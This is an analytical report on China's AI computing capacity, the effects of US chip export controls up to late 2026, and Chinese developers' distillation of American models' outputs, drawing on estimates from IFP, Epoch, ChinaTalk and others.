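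Much of this disagreement arises because the sources calculate shares of different totals. IFP estimates that China rents a million H100-equivalents out of a total of 4.6 million, or 22%. ChinaTalk's figure of 1.2 million for November is about a fifth of all Chinese compute, but a third of the compute that China could use to train the most advanced models, because many of the chips inside China are too weak or too scattered for that. Hutong's 30% would be consistent with these estimates if its total mainly counts modern chips. The share also changes over time. Before the November restrictions, IFP expected rented compute to reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, out of a total of 8.8 million, or 32%.

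Epoch's estimate of smuggling is also closer to IFP's than it looks. Epoch says smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, but its total excludes rented chips. Adding ChinaTalk's figure of about a million rented H100-equivalents lowers the smuggled share to about 23%.

A second article in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* series estimated China's computing power from demand. It found that serving chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses takes at least 431,000 H100-equivalents, and training another 128,000. Assuming that only 20% of installed chips are working at a given moment, it put the total at 2.8 million, the same as the count of supply. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the author considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, and those values would give totals of 5.6 million and 1.9 million.

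Chinese industry figures measure computing power in exaflops, or billions of billions of calculations per second. The research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur expect China to have 2,576.5 exaflops of AI computing power in 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an earlier official count of 788 exaflops for June 2025, based on 16-bit calculations. If the 2026 forecast uses the same measure, it equals about 2.6 million H100s, compared with IFP's figure of 3.6 million without the rented chips. The difference is about as large as the fifth that IFP attributes to smuggling. Owners may be reluctant to report smuggled chips, but the match could be a coincidence.

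### Five to one, sixteen to one and a hundred to one

The most common comparison is that the United States has five times as much compute as China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the total performance in a dataset of AI supercomputers and China 15%. AI Futures Project gave the same shares for all advanced AI chips in 2024 and expected them to hold through 2027. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100-equivalents gives China a similar share, about 14% of the 20 million sold worldwide, even though it includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

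The American lead is larger for the compute that matters most at the frontier. Tao, citing the research organisation RAND, puts the US advantage in large clusters of powerful chips at up to ten to one. IFP estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China. The ratio can be much higher than five to one because many chips in China are used for other work, such as ranking videos, and many companies share the rest. AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had between 5% and 10% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek had barely 1%.

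China could narrow this gap by pooling its chips. In AI Futures Project's own scenario, China starts doing so in 2026 and eventually puts 10% of the world's compute into one national project, while the leading American project has 15% to 20%. In late 2026, though, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent were still making separate plans to buy chips. The 16-to-1 estimate describes how the two countries use their chips now, and a determined Chinese government could change that ratio faster than it could change the five-to-one ratio.

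Goldman Sachs expected Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle to invest about $764 billion in 2026, roughly 7.5 times the $102 billion it expected from Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, according to Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*. These sums also cover buildings, power and equipment unrelated to AI. AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that export controls have made compute 60% more expensive in China. If so, the US companies' spending would buy about 12 times as much compute. Chinese companies' shortage of money is partly separate from their shortage of chips. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, named both compute and capital as constraints on Chinese AI companies in testimony to a House committee in April 2026.

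The gap is largest in production. Feith reported in June for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that IFP expected the United States to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026 and Huawei the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. The United States would produce 43 to 111 times as much as Huawei. A B300 does about 2.5 times as many calculations as an H100, so US production that year would equal about 17 million H100s, nearly four times the total stock available to Chinese developers. Epoch AI estimates a smaller gap, with Huawei's 2026 output of computing power at just under 4% of Nvidia's, according to ServerNews.

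China's share of the world's compute is much higher than its share of chip production because most of the chips it uses are American designs. IFP expected American designs to still provide about 65% of China's compute in 2027.

### Why China cannot simply make the chips it lacks

A factory makes a processor by projecting patterns of light onto a silicon wafer, etching away material and repeating the process layer by layer. Finer patterns allow more transistors per chip. The finest require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML has managed to build machines that use it. Export controls keep these machines out of China, so SMIC, the state-backed manufacturer on which Huawei depends, has to use older machines whose light has a much longer wavelength. SMIC can still make fairly fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, slightly shifted, but each extra exposure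 takes time and adds a chance of error.

In this way, SMIC can make chips of the "7-nanometre" generation, which TSMC first mass-produced in 2018. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes SMIC as stuck at that level. Blablová and Rahman reported in July 2025 that fewer than half of SMIC's chips at that level worked, against about 90% of TSMC's. At that yield, SMIC has to process at least 1.8 times as many wafers as TSMC to get the same number of usable chips.

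SMIC also has few wafers to spare. An analyst at Maybank told The Straits Times that SMIC's factories were running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reports that SMIC's monthly capacity grew from about 1.02 million to 1.12 million wafers in the year to September 2026. That 10% increase covers all of SMIC's production, including the older kinds of chip used in cars and appliances.

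Large AI models need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as well as fast processors, because their parameters have to move repeatedly from memory to the processor and ordinary memory is too slow. HBM solves this by stacking memory chips and placing the stack right next to the processor. The memory maker CXMT has begun producing HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to the Hindustan Times. ServerNews reports that Epoch AI considers HBM the main obstacle to expanding China's production of AI chips. If that is right, expanding or improving SMIC would not help much until CXMT improved as well.

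The last obstacle is software. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, which Nvidia has been developing since 2007. Huawei introduced its equivalent, CANN, in 2019, and developers complain of bugs, crashes and poor documentation, according to Blablová and Rahman. They found that more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. They also cite tests by DeepSeek in which Huawei's Ascend 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance. ChinaTalk counts each 910C as 77% of an H100, based on the chip's specifications. Using DeepSeek's figure instead would lower the Chinese total by about 110,000 H100-equivalents.

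Software is the obstacle where China has made the clearest recent progress, at least for inference. Freedom Bunker's *China's Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, with two hours of data comparing the chips to Nvidia's Blackwell. In those two hours, the system could reuse earlier results for 97% of the input, which made the work much lighter. Training a frontier model is harder, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks and one faulty chip can hold up the others.

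### What happens when Huawei links more chips together

Huawei tries to compensate for its weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs so they can work together on one model. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 does the same with 72 Blackwell chips. The table shows totals for each system, calculated by multiplying the individual chip specifications that Blablová and Rahman list by the number of chips.

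| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing (16-bit) | 289 petaflops | 162 petaflops | 1.8 |
| Memory | 49 terabytes | 14 terabytes | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 terabytes per second | 576 terabytes per second | 2.1 |
| Power, chips only | 269 kilowatts | 72 kilowatts | 3.7 |
| Price | $8 million | about $2.5 million for the chips alone | |

A petaflop is a thousandth of an exaflop. The CloudMatrix price comes from Wang at Hutong, and the Nvidia price is calculated from Epoch's estimate of about $35,000 per chip. A complete NVL72 costs more than its chips, so the true price difference is smaller than the table shows. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* estimates that CloudMatrix is about half as cost-efficient as the systems available to American companies.

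On paper, Huawei has built the more powerful machine. A Chinese developer who could afford a few of them would be at least as well equipped as an American with the same number of NVL72s, except for a higher power bill and weaker software. The $8 million price is also less unreasonable than it sounds, because Nvidia's restricted chips are so expensive in China. Tom's Hardware reports that a rack of B300s that costs about $600,000 elsewhere sold for $2.8 million in China in October. At the same markup, the chips for an NVL72 would cost nearly $12 million.

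Each CloudMatrix uses 384 chips that could have gone to another customer. To match the processing of a single NVL72, Huawei needs about 215 of its chips instead of 72, and those 215 contain twice as much memory. AI Futures Project likewise concludes that Huawei needs about twice the wafer area and twice the memory area for the same performance, even with wafers from TSMC and memory from Samsung. With SMIC's wafers and CXMT's memory, it would need even more of both. Linking chips makes it possible to train a large model on Chinese hardware, but it uses more processors and memory, the two things China has the most trouble making.

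### Forecasts to 2028

The most optimistic forecast, from the bank UBS, is that Chinese companies could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, the Hindustan Times reports. This is a share of the Chinese market, so it could rise because Chinese factories make far more chips or because American chips disappear from the market. If China used 5 million chips in a year and 2 million were Chinese, the share would be 40%. If imports then stopped and Chinese production barely grew, the share would be close to 100%, even though China would have less than half as many chips.

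Real growth depends on SMIC and CXMT adding capacity and wasting less of it. There are some signs of progress. Huawei says it will release the Ascend 960DT, a training chip, in the first quarter of 2027, nine months early, according to ServerNews. IDC now expects China to have 2,576.5 exaflops in 2026, close to the 2,782 it had projected for 2028, though imported chips may explain part of that increase. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms expert who expects domestic chips to spread quickly, still told Global Times that the performance gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time", and said the most advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck.

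The Council on Foreign Relations made the most pessimistic forecast. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, which it considered generous. It still expected Huawei's output to fall from 5% of Nvidia's total computing power to 4% and then 2%. The 2027 figure requires Nvidia's output to grow roughly fourfold in a year while Huawei's doubles, so it depends as much on Nvidia's growth as on Huawei's difficulties. The 2026 forecast has held up well. Tom's Hardware reports that the Financial Times expected Huawei to make 1.6 million chips, fewer than the council assumed, and Epoch puts Huawei below 4%.

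The same Financial Times report put the total supply of Chinese-designed chips in 2026 at up to 3.5 million, against demand far above 5 million. About a million of those chips came from foreign factories. That foreign-made supply is now at risk because the November rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to order from TSMC and Samsung, and both have started withholding shipments from some Chinese customers. Forecasts from before November may therefore be too high, including IFP's 8.8 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2027. If rented compute stayed at one million instead of growing to 2.8 million, and nothing made up the difference, the total would be 7 million.

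Chinese companies would like to replace Nvidia's chips with domestic ones. Tencent planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips and computing services in 2027 and may move up to half of that to Chinese suppliers, according to a Reuters report relayed by Freedom Bunker. But the factories are full, so more spending will not quickly produce more chips. AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of advanced chips on its own only in the early 2030s, or in the late 2030s if the United States tightens its controls on equipment and components and enforces them well.

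### Can electricity make up for the shortage of chips?

China is building power plants much faster than its data centres need them, and many people see this as its great advantage in AI. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of power that could help narrow the gap with the United States. Global Times reports that a data centre campus with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts opened in Inner Mongolia in August 2026.

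Abundant power makes Chinese chips more practical. By the figures in the table, a CloudMatrix uses about twice as much electricity per calculation as an NVL72. That could rule it out in a country where data centres struggle to get power, but in China it mainly adds to the cost.

But China has too few chips to use all the electricity it could supply. If each Huawei chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, twice its own rating, to allow for cooling and other equipment, the campus in Inner Mongolia could power about 1.4 million chips. That is nearly all that Huawei was expected to make in 2026, so if China built ten such campuses, it would have few chips for nine of them. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors after the November restrictions that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centres. It would be unlikely to consider this if power were the main constraint.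 Treating electricity as computing power is an example of what Qian calls mistaking resources for useful capabilities.

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by contrast, considers energy supply and transmission the main limits on new data centres in the United States and allied countries. Power shortages there could therefore help China indirectly by slowing the American build-up. AI Futures Project thinks that the United States can find enough power through 2028 but that a longer contest would favour China. By the 2030s China may have enough chips of its own to use its spare electricity. For an American pause of a year or two beginning now, the number of chips matters far more than electricity.

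## What have US export controls achieved?

US export controls have left Chinese developers with fewer and more expensive chips, but nobody has established how many months this has delayed them. The controls began in October 2022. Since then, China's best models have mostly stayed within a year of America's, and supporters and critics of the controls both cite that record.

### From the first chip rules to the H200

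An export control requires sellers to get a government licence before they supply certain goods to certain buyers. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes these rules and decides whether to grant licences. Its rule of 7 October 2022 covered advanced AI chips, computers containing them and some of the equipment used to make the chips (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023).

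The 2022 rule applied to chips that both calculated fast and exchanged data fast with other chips. Nvidia therefore made the H800, essentially an H100 with slower data exchange, which it could sell in China for about a year. *From Chips to LLMs* (Kumar and Sahu, 2026) reports that DeepSeek trained R1 mainly on H800s it had stockpiled. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the gap in October 2023 by setting the limit mainly on processing power, and Nvidia designed the much slower H20 to fit under it. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls to delay both China's AI and its chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

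Under Donald Trump, the US first tightened its chip export controls and then loosened them. In April 2025 his administration began requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip, which stopped sales to China, but in July it said it would grant the licences. That December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security followed in January 2026 by reviewing applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

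Kumar and Sahu write that ten approved Chinese companies could each buy up to 75,000 H200s, which they call a marginal concession next to what American companies are building. But 750,000 H200s would have increased China's compute, as ChinaTalk counted it, by more than a quarter. Beijing prevented this by telling customs agents in January 2026 to block H200s and telling companies not to buy them unless necessary. By late April Nvidia had sold none to China, and US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was because "The Chinese central government has not let them buy the chips".

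Another reversal made it easier for Chinese companies to get chips abroad. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued that January. The rule had absorbed an older licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China. BIS did not clarify until 31 May 2026 that this requirement still applied, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026). It is unclear how many chips went to these companies in the meantime, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, and data centres that had received them could keep using them.

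### The rule on overseas data centres

A Chinese company could also rent chips that stayed in Malaysia. BIS restricted this with a rule it released on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the purpose as preventing companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

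Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre if they know it gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so the rule also covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. The rule applies in the same way to companies from Macau and from countries under a US arms embargo.

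The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of calculations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. That equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of roughly a million H100s.

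The rule can also affect chips that are already abroad. If a data centre later starts serving Chinese companies above the limit, its operator needs permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if a data centre will not say who its customers are, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Commercial recommendation systems are exempt, so Chinese companies can still rent chips to rank videos or products.

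Data centres that share work over a network count as one site, but Chinese companies could still rent from many unconnected sites, each below the limit. Such scattered chips would be of little use for training a frontier model, which takes thousands of chips working together, but they could be enough for inference. Kimi K3 fits on a few dozen H100s, so a site with 700 could run many copies of it. The Chinese law firm AnJie Broad adds in *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) that it is unclear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of a site's Chinese customers combined. If it applies to each customer, one site could legally rent 700 H100s to each of ten companies.

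Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Firms headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, without this licence, but would still need a licence to serve a large Chinese developer from it. The rule also requires licences for the United Arab Emirates, except for preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

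Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit had 90 days to get a licence. In guidance on 1 December, BIS set the deadline at 17 February 2027 and said it would decide applications case by case, VOA reports. According to AnJie Broad, operators must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. How much compute Chinese developers lose will depend largely on how many of these licences BIS grants.

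### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would extend American restrictions on chipmaking equipment to foreign suppliers. It was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include it in the final annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has done every year for half a century. The bill would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more oversight of chip exports, and the Chip Security Act, which targets smuggling. The administration had not endorsed any of the three in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

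The Netherlands has blocked sales of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019, and in 2023 it extended the restrictions to the most advanced of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The MATCH Act would restrict most of the remaining DUV machines, as well as repairs and software updates at designated Chinese factories.

Under the bill, Washington would first have 150 days, with a possible 90-day extension, to persuade its allies to adopt comparable restrictions. If diplomacy failed, the Commerce Department would have to impose them itself (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If the bill became law at the end of December, the deadline would fall between late May and late August 2027. The Netherlands opposes the bill with the support of Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden, according to Xinhua's *European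 allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said allies should agree on controls instead of having them imposed.

### Evidence that the controls slow Chinese developers

Companies began to revise their plans within days of the November rule. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that "everyone is actually having less compute, advanced compute, to work with" and that Tencent's next models would probably take longer to train, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Alibaba's warning about its data centre target came a day later. Executives may have a motive to blame US rules for delays, but lenders and suppliers also acted as though Chinese companies would have less compute. The Straits Times reported that bankers had paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips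 at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. At least two of Nvidia's server partners also suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia.

All of this is evidence that Chinese companies expect to have less compute, but not yet that their models are worse. Alibaba released its flagship Qwen4-Max the week the rule took effect.

Zhipu's GLM-5.5 may be the first model the rule delays. Reuters' sources said the model, originally expected in November, was behind schedule, and one said the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to VOA. The rule probably doesn't explain why GLM-5.5 was already late, because a model due in November should have been nearly finished when the rule took effect, and data centres with existing Chinese customers had until February to get a licence. The rule could explain a further delay if Zhipu had counted on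 rented chips to finish the model or serve it to customers.

Moonshot expects a larger effect. A person familiar with its operations said that losing all its overseas compute could lengthen the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. Even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before, doubling the interval from six months to twelve would add three months to Moonshot's average lag, because its latest model would be three months older on average. The effect on China's lag would be smaller, since other Chinese companies release models in between. BIS could also reduce the effect by licensing some of Moonshot's suppliers.

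Chip prices are the best evidence that the controls restrict supply. In October 2026 a rack of B300s cost more than four times as much in China as elsewhere. If smugglers could easily meet demand, they would undercut each other until the price was much lower. The average markup on Chinese compute is only about 60%, probably because companies also use legal, rented and domestic chips.

A rich company can afford a 60% markup on compute. Alibaba increased its capital spending by 60% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, just enough to buy the same amount of compute at a 60% higher price. But its compute purchases would then not have grown, while American companies were expanding quickly. Start-ups are less able to absorb the markup. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, told The Straits Times that Moonshot and MiniMax are the most vulnerable to the new rule because they would have to rent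 computing power from their larger rivals.

The equipment controls may have had the most lasting effect. They are a large part of the reason more than half of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips are unusable. Kumar and Sahu put the usable share of its next-generation "5-nanometre" chips at about 20%, too low to be commercially viable. David Dai of the broker Bernstein thinks China's chipmakers cannot make finer circuit patterns with the tools they have, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026).

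Yet China had time to stock up on those tools, because the US and its allies tightened the rules in steps and each step gave buyers a warning. Chinese companies accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024. By one estimate, their factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. The MATCH Act's negotiating period would give buyers another warning, although the ban on servicing would make stockpiled machines less useful.

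### Evidence that the controls leak or backfire

Chinese developers have still obtained large numbers of restricted chips by buying them from smugglers and renting them legally abroad. The penalties for smuggling look small compared with the trade. Kumar and Sahu count nearly $420 million in penalties in the year to June 2026, about a sixth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case alone. They add that even modest numbers of smuggled chips can help China's most advanced research, because those chips are often among the newest.

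Supporters of the controls reply that leakage is a reason to enforce them better, and the November rule targets the largest known channel. High black-market prices show that smuggling has fallen far short of demand. But those prices also make smuggling more profitable, so it may grow as rented chips become scarcer.

Critics such as Kumar and Sahu also argue that the gap in chips has grown while the gap in models has shrunk. They cite a Stanford estimate that the performance gap fell from over 30 percentage points in May 2023 to 2.7% in March 2026. Percentage gaps exaggerate the change, but China's lag in months has not clearly grown either. One possible explanation is that a rule from 2023 might have had little effect on models until years later, because Chinese developers could keep training on chips they had stockpiled, weaker ones Nvidia sold them legally, and rented ones.

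Scarcity may also have made Chinese developers more inventive. Kumar and Sahu point to the "mixture of experts" design of DeepSeek V4, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Such a model has many specialised groups of parameters and uses only a few of them for each piece of text, which greatly reduces the number of calculations. DeepSeek also worked with Huawei before V4's launch so that the model would run well on Huawei's chips.

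These savings are probably real, but the basic idea did not depend on scarcity. Google was developing mixture-of-experts models years before the first controls. American companies can also adopt the methods DeepSeek publishes and apply them to far more chips. The design also leaves some problems of weak hardware unsolved, because the specialised parts often sit on different chips and must constantly exchange data. Kumar and Sahu note that chips running a large model can spend up to half their time on communication, and that Chinese clusters have slower connections than Nvidia's.

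The more serious argument that controls backfire is that they encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would eventually make the controls useless. According to Kumar and Sahu, China met less than 10% of its demand for AI chips in 2020 and 41% in 2025, while Nvidia's share of the market fell from over 95% to under 60%. Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of equipment sales in China has grown from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. A scholar who advises the Chinese government told The Straits Times that China would rather see the new restrictions as "a window period to grow ourselves".

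Beijing's treatment of the H200 makes the backfire argument harder to judge. It suggests that Chinese officials think Nvidia's chips take business from domestic chipmakers, as the argument assumes. But it also shows that Beijing is willing to keep Nvidia out on its own initiative. If Washington had allowed unlimited sales, Beijing might have blocked some of them and subsidised Huawei anyway. In that case, the controls caused only part of the growth in Chinese chipmaking. The industry's 41% market share also overstates its independence, since TSMC made many of the chips that Huawei sold.

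The argument is stronger against the MATCH Act, because Chinese factories still want to buy foreign tools. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said in October that the proposed restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology. ASML has an interest in saying so, because it expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China. But those sales also help pay for the research that keeps ASML and other foreign toolmakers ahead. According to the Hindustan Times, a ban on servicing could also lead Chinese factories to hand their machines to Shanghai Aishengna, a would-be competitor that could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart.

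These costs would mostly come later than the benefits. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the performance gap to widen in the near term, while the shift to domestic chips could make China less vulnerable over time. The near-term effect matters more for a US pause in the next year or two, but the growth of China's chip industry could matter more if a pause lasted into the 2030s.

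### Why a steady lag is hard to interpret

If China was seven months behind when the controls began and is seven months behind now, we can't tell from the lag alone whether the controls worked. China might have advanced at the American pace without them, in which case they did nothing. But if China would have advanced 20% faster than the United States without them, it would have gained a fifth of a month every month and closed the gap in 35 months, by September 2025. In that case the controls are responsible for the entire American lead.

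The controls could also have delayed China by a fixed amount. If compute costs 60% more in China, a given budget buys 62.5% as much. Suppose the compute needed for a frontier model triples every year. That requirement would then grow by 60% in about five months. A Chinese developer whose budget grew at the same rate would therefore reach each level about five months later than it would have without the controls. The lag would stay constant, but the controls would account for most of it. The true effect could be smaller, because developers can copy others' work or use their chips more efficiently.

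Epoch AI's estimate of China's average lag covers 2023 to 2025, after the first controls had begun, so there is no good earlier period to compare it with. Comparing the lag before and after a later rule does not help much either, because Chinese companies stocked up on chips beforehand and found other sources afterward. These companies were also learning from American models and struggling to raise as much money as their American competitors, which would have affected the lag with or without controls.

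The backfire argument has the same problem. Showing that controls increased investment in Chinese chips requires knowing how much China would have invested without them. The growth in Chinese chipmakers' market share combines the effects of the US controls, Beijing's own restrictions and improvements in their chips.

### What to look for in 2027

The rule on overseas data centres should provide better evidence, because it affects some Chinese companies much more than others. Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on rented chips, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on domestic systems. If the lost compute matters, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall behind DeepSeek and Zhipu after February.

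The effect will take time to appear. On its six-month schedule, Moonshot would release the successor to Kimi K3 around January 2027, before the deadline. The model after that, due around July, would be the first that Moonshot had to train mostly under the new restrictions. These are the most useful results to look for:

| What to observe | If the controls are holding China back | If they make little difference |
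|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's major release due around July 2027 | Comes months late or trails by more than usual | Comes on time with the usual lag |
| Moonshot and Alibaba compared with DeepSeek and Zhipu | Moonshot and Alibaba lose ground | No clear change |
| Models trained entirely on Chinese chips | Trail by more than models trained on Nvidia chips | Perform about as well |
| China's average lag over the year | Grows | Stays about the same |

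Chan calls the performance of models trained entirely on domestic chips "the real benchmark going forward". Triolo considers 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Success would show that the controls had lost much of their power to hold China back, though they could still have slowed China until its own chips were good enough.

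These observations mean little unless Chinese developers lose compute. If BIS licenses most of the existing data centres, or smugglers replace the compute that the rule takes away, a steady lag would not show how much compute matters. To check this, one would need to know how many licences BIS grants and whether Nvidia chips become even more expensive in China.

American companies are also trying to stop Chinese developers from training on their models' outputs, which could slow China too. Chan expects those efforts to affect smaller updates first, because these depend mostly on post-training. Chan expects the loss of overseas compute to affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. If smaller updates get weaker but flagship models still arrive on time, the measures against copying would be the more likely cause, whereas late flagship models would point to the chip controls.

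A moderate effect could be hard to detect within a year. If China fell from the American pace to 80% of it, the lag would grow by only 2.4 months over 12 months, and the release of Kimi K3 cut the measured lag by about that much. Averages over the whole year would be safer to compare than measurements taken just after a launch. The lag could also stay the same because American companies had slowed down. Counting the ECI points the best Chinese model gains during the year could rule that out.

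## How much of China's progress depends on American progress?

The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that Chinese models would be about 13 months behind American ones, instead of six or seven, if Chinese developers could not train on the outputs of American models. ChinaTalk considers this estimate the best work on the question so far. There is strong evidence that Chinese companies train on American outputs on a large scale, but weaker evidence for how much they gain. Most of the estimated gain would disappear if IFP used a lower but defensible figure for the American advantage in compute.

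This kind of distillation is one form of fast following, which is everything a developer gains because someone else went first. Chinese developers can also read American research, rebuild a product once they know it works, wait for training data to get cheaper, hire people from American companies, and steal secrets. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader.

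### How one model learns from another

In distillation, a student model learns to predict the text a teacher model wrote in response to a developer's prompts. This resembles pretraining, except that the text comes from a capable model instead of the internet.

"Distillation" used to have a narrower meaning. In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described a method in which a student model learns the probability that a teacher model assigns to each possible output. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that outsiders cannot do this with a model they reach over the internet, because its owner doesn't provide the probabilities, so they can only imitate the model's text.

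The most useful text is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The answer to a maths problem may be a single number, but the reasoning shows the student how to get there. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes other uses of the teacher, which can write practice tasks, remove errors from the student's training data, or grade the student's attempts. A good grader matters most when no simple test exists. A simple program can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but it takes a capable model to judge whether someone has converted a large codebase into another language without breaking anything.

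Distillation is a normal part of AI development. American companies use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. It becomes adversarial when the owner of the original model forbids it. The Chinese cases breached the American companies' terms of service, as Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee.

DeepSeek showed how well distillation can work when it used R1 to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Anson Ho compares the results in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A model's active parameters are the ones it uses for each piece of text.

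| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition maths) | GPQA Diamond (expert science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Second student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Third student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The second student model kept most of R1's ability in competition maths with well under half the active parameters, but the smallest lost most of that ability. Ho doubts that a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could be as broadly capable, but this limit would matter little to companies such as Moonshot, whose flagship models are very large.

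Ho worries more that gains on a few tests may not carry over to others. Distillation cut the pretraining compute needed severalfold on the science test, but more than a hundredfold on another maths test. For broader evidence, he uses Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute that beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text, though distillation was only one part of its training. Ho concludes, with little confidence, that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad ability severalfold.

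### What the companies have disclosed

Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges (a prompt and the model's reply) with Claude. In September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) made much larger claims. The September counts in the table are from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

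| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million | June and July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Accused again | – |

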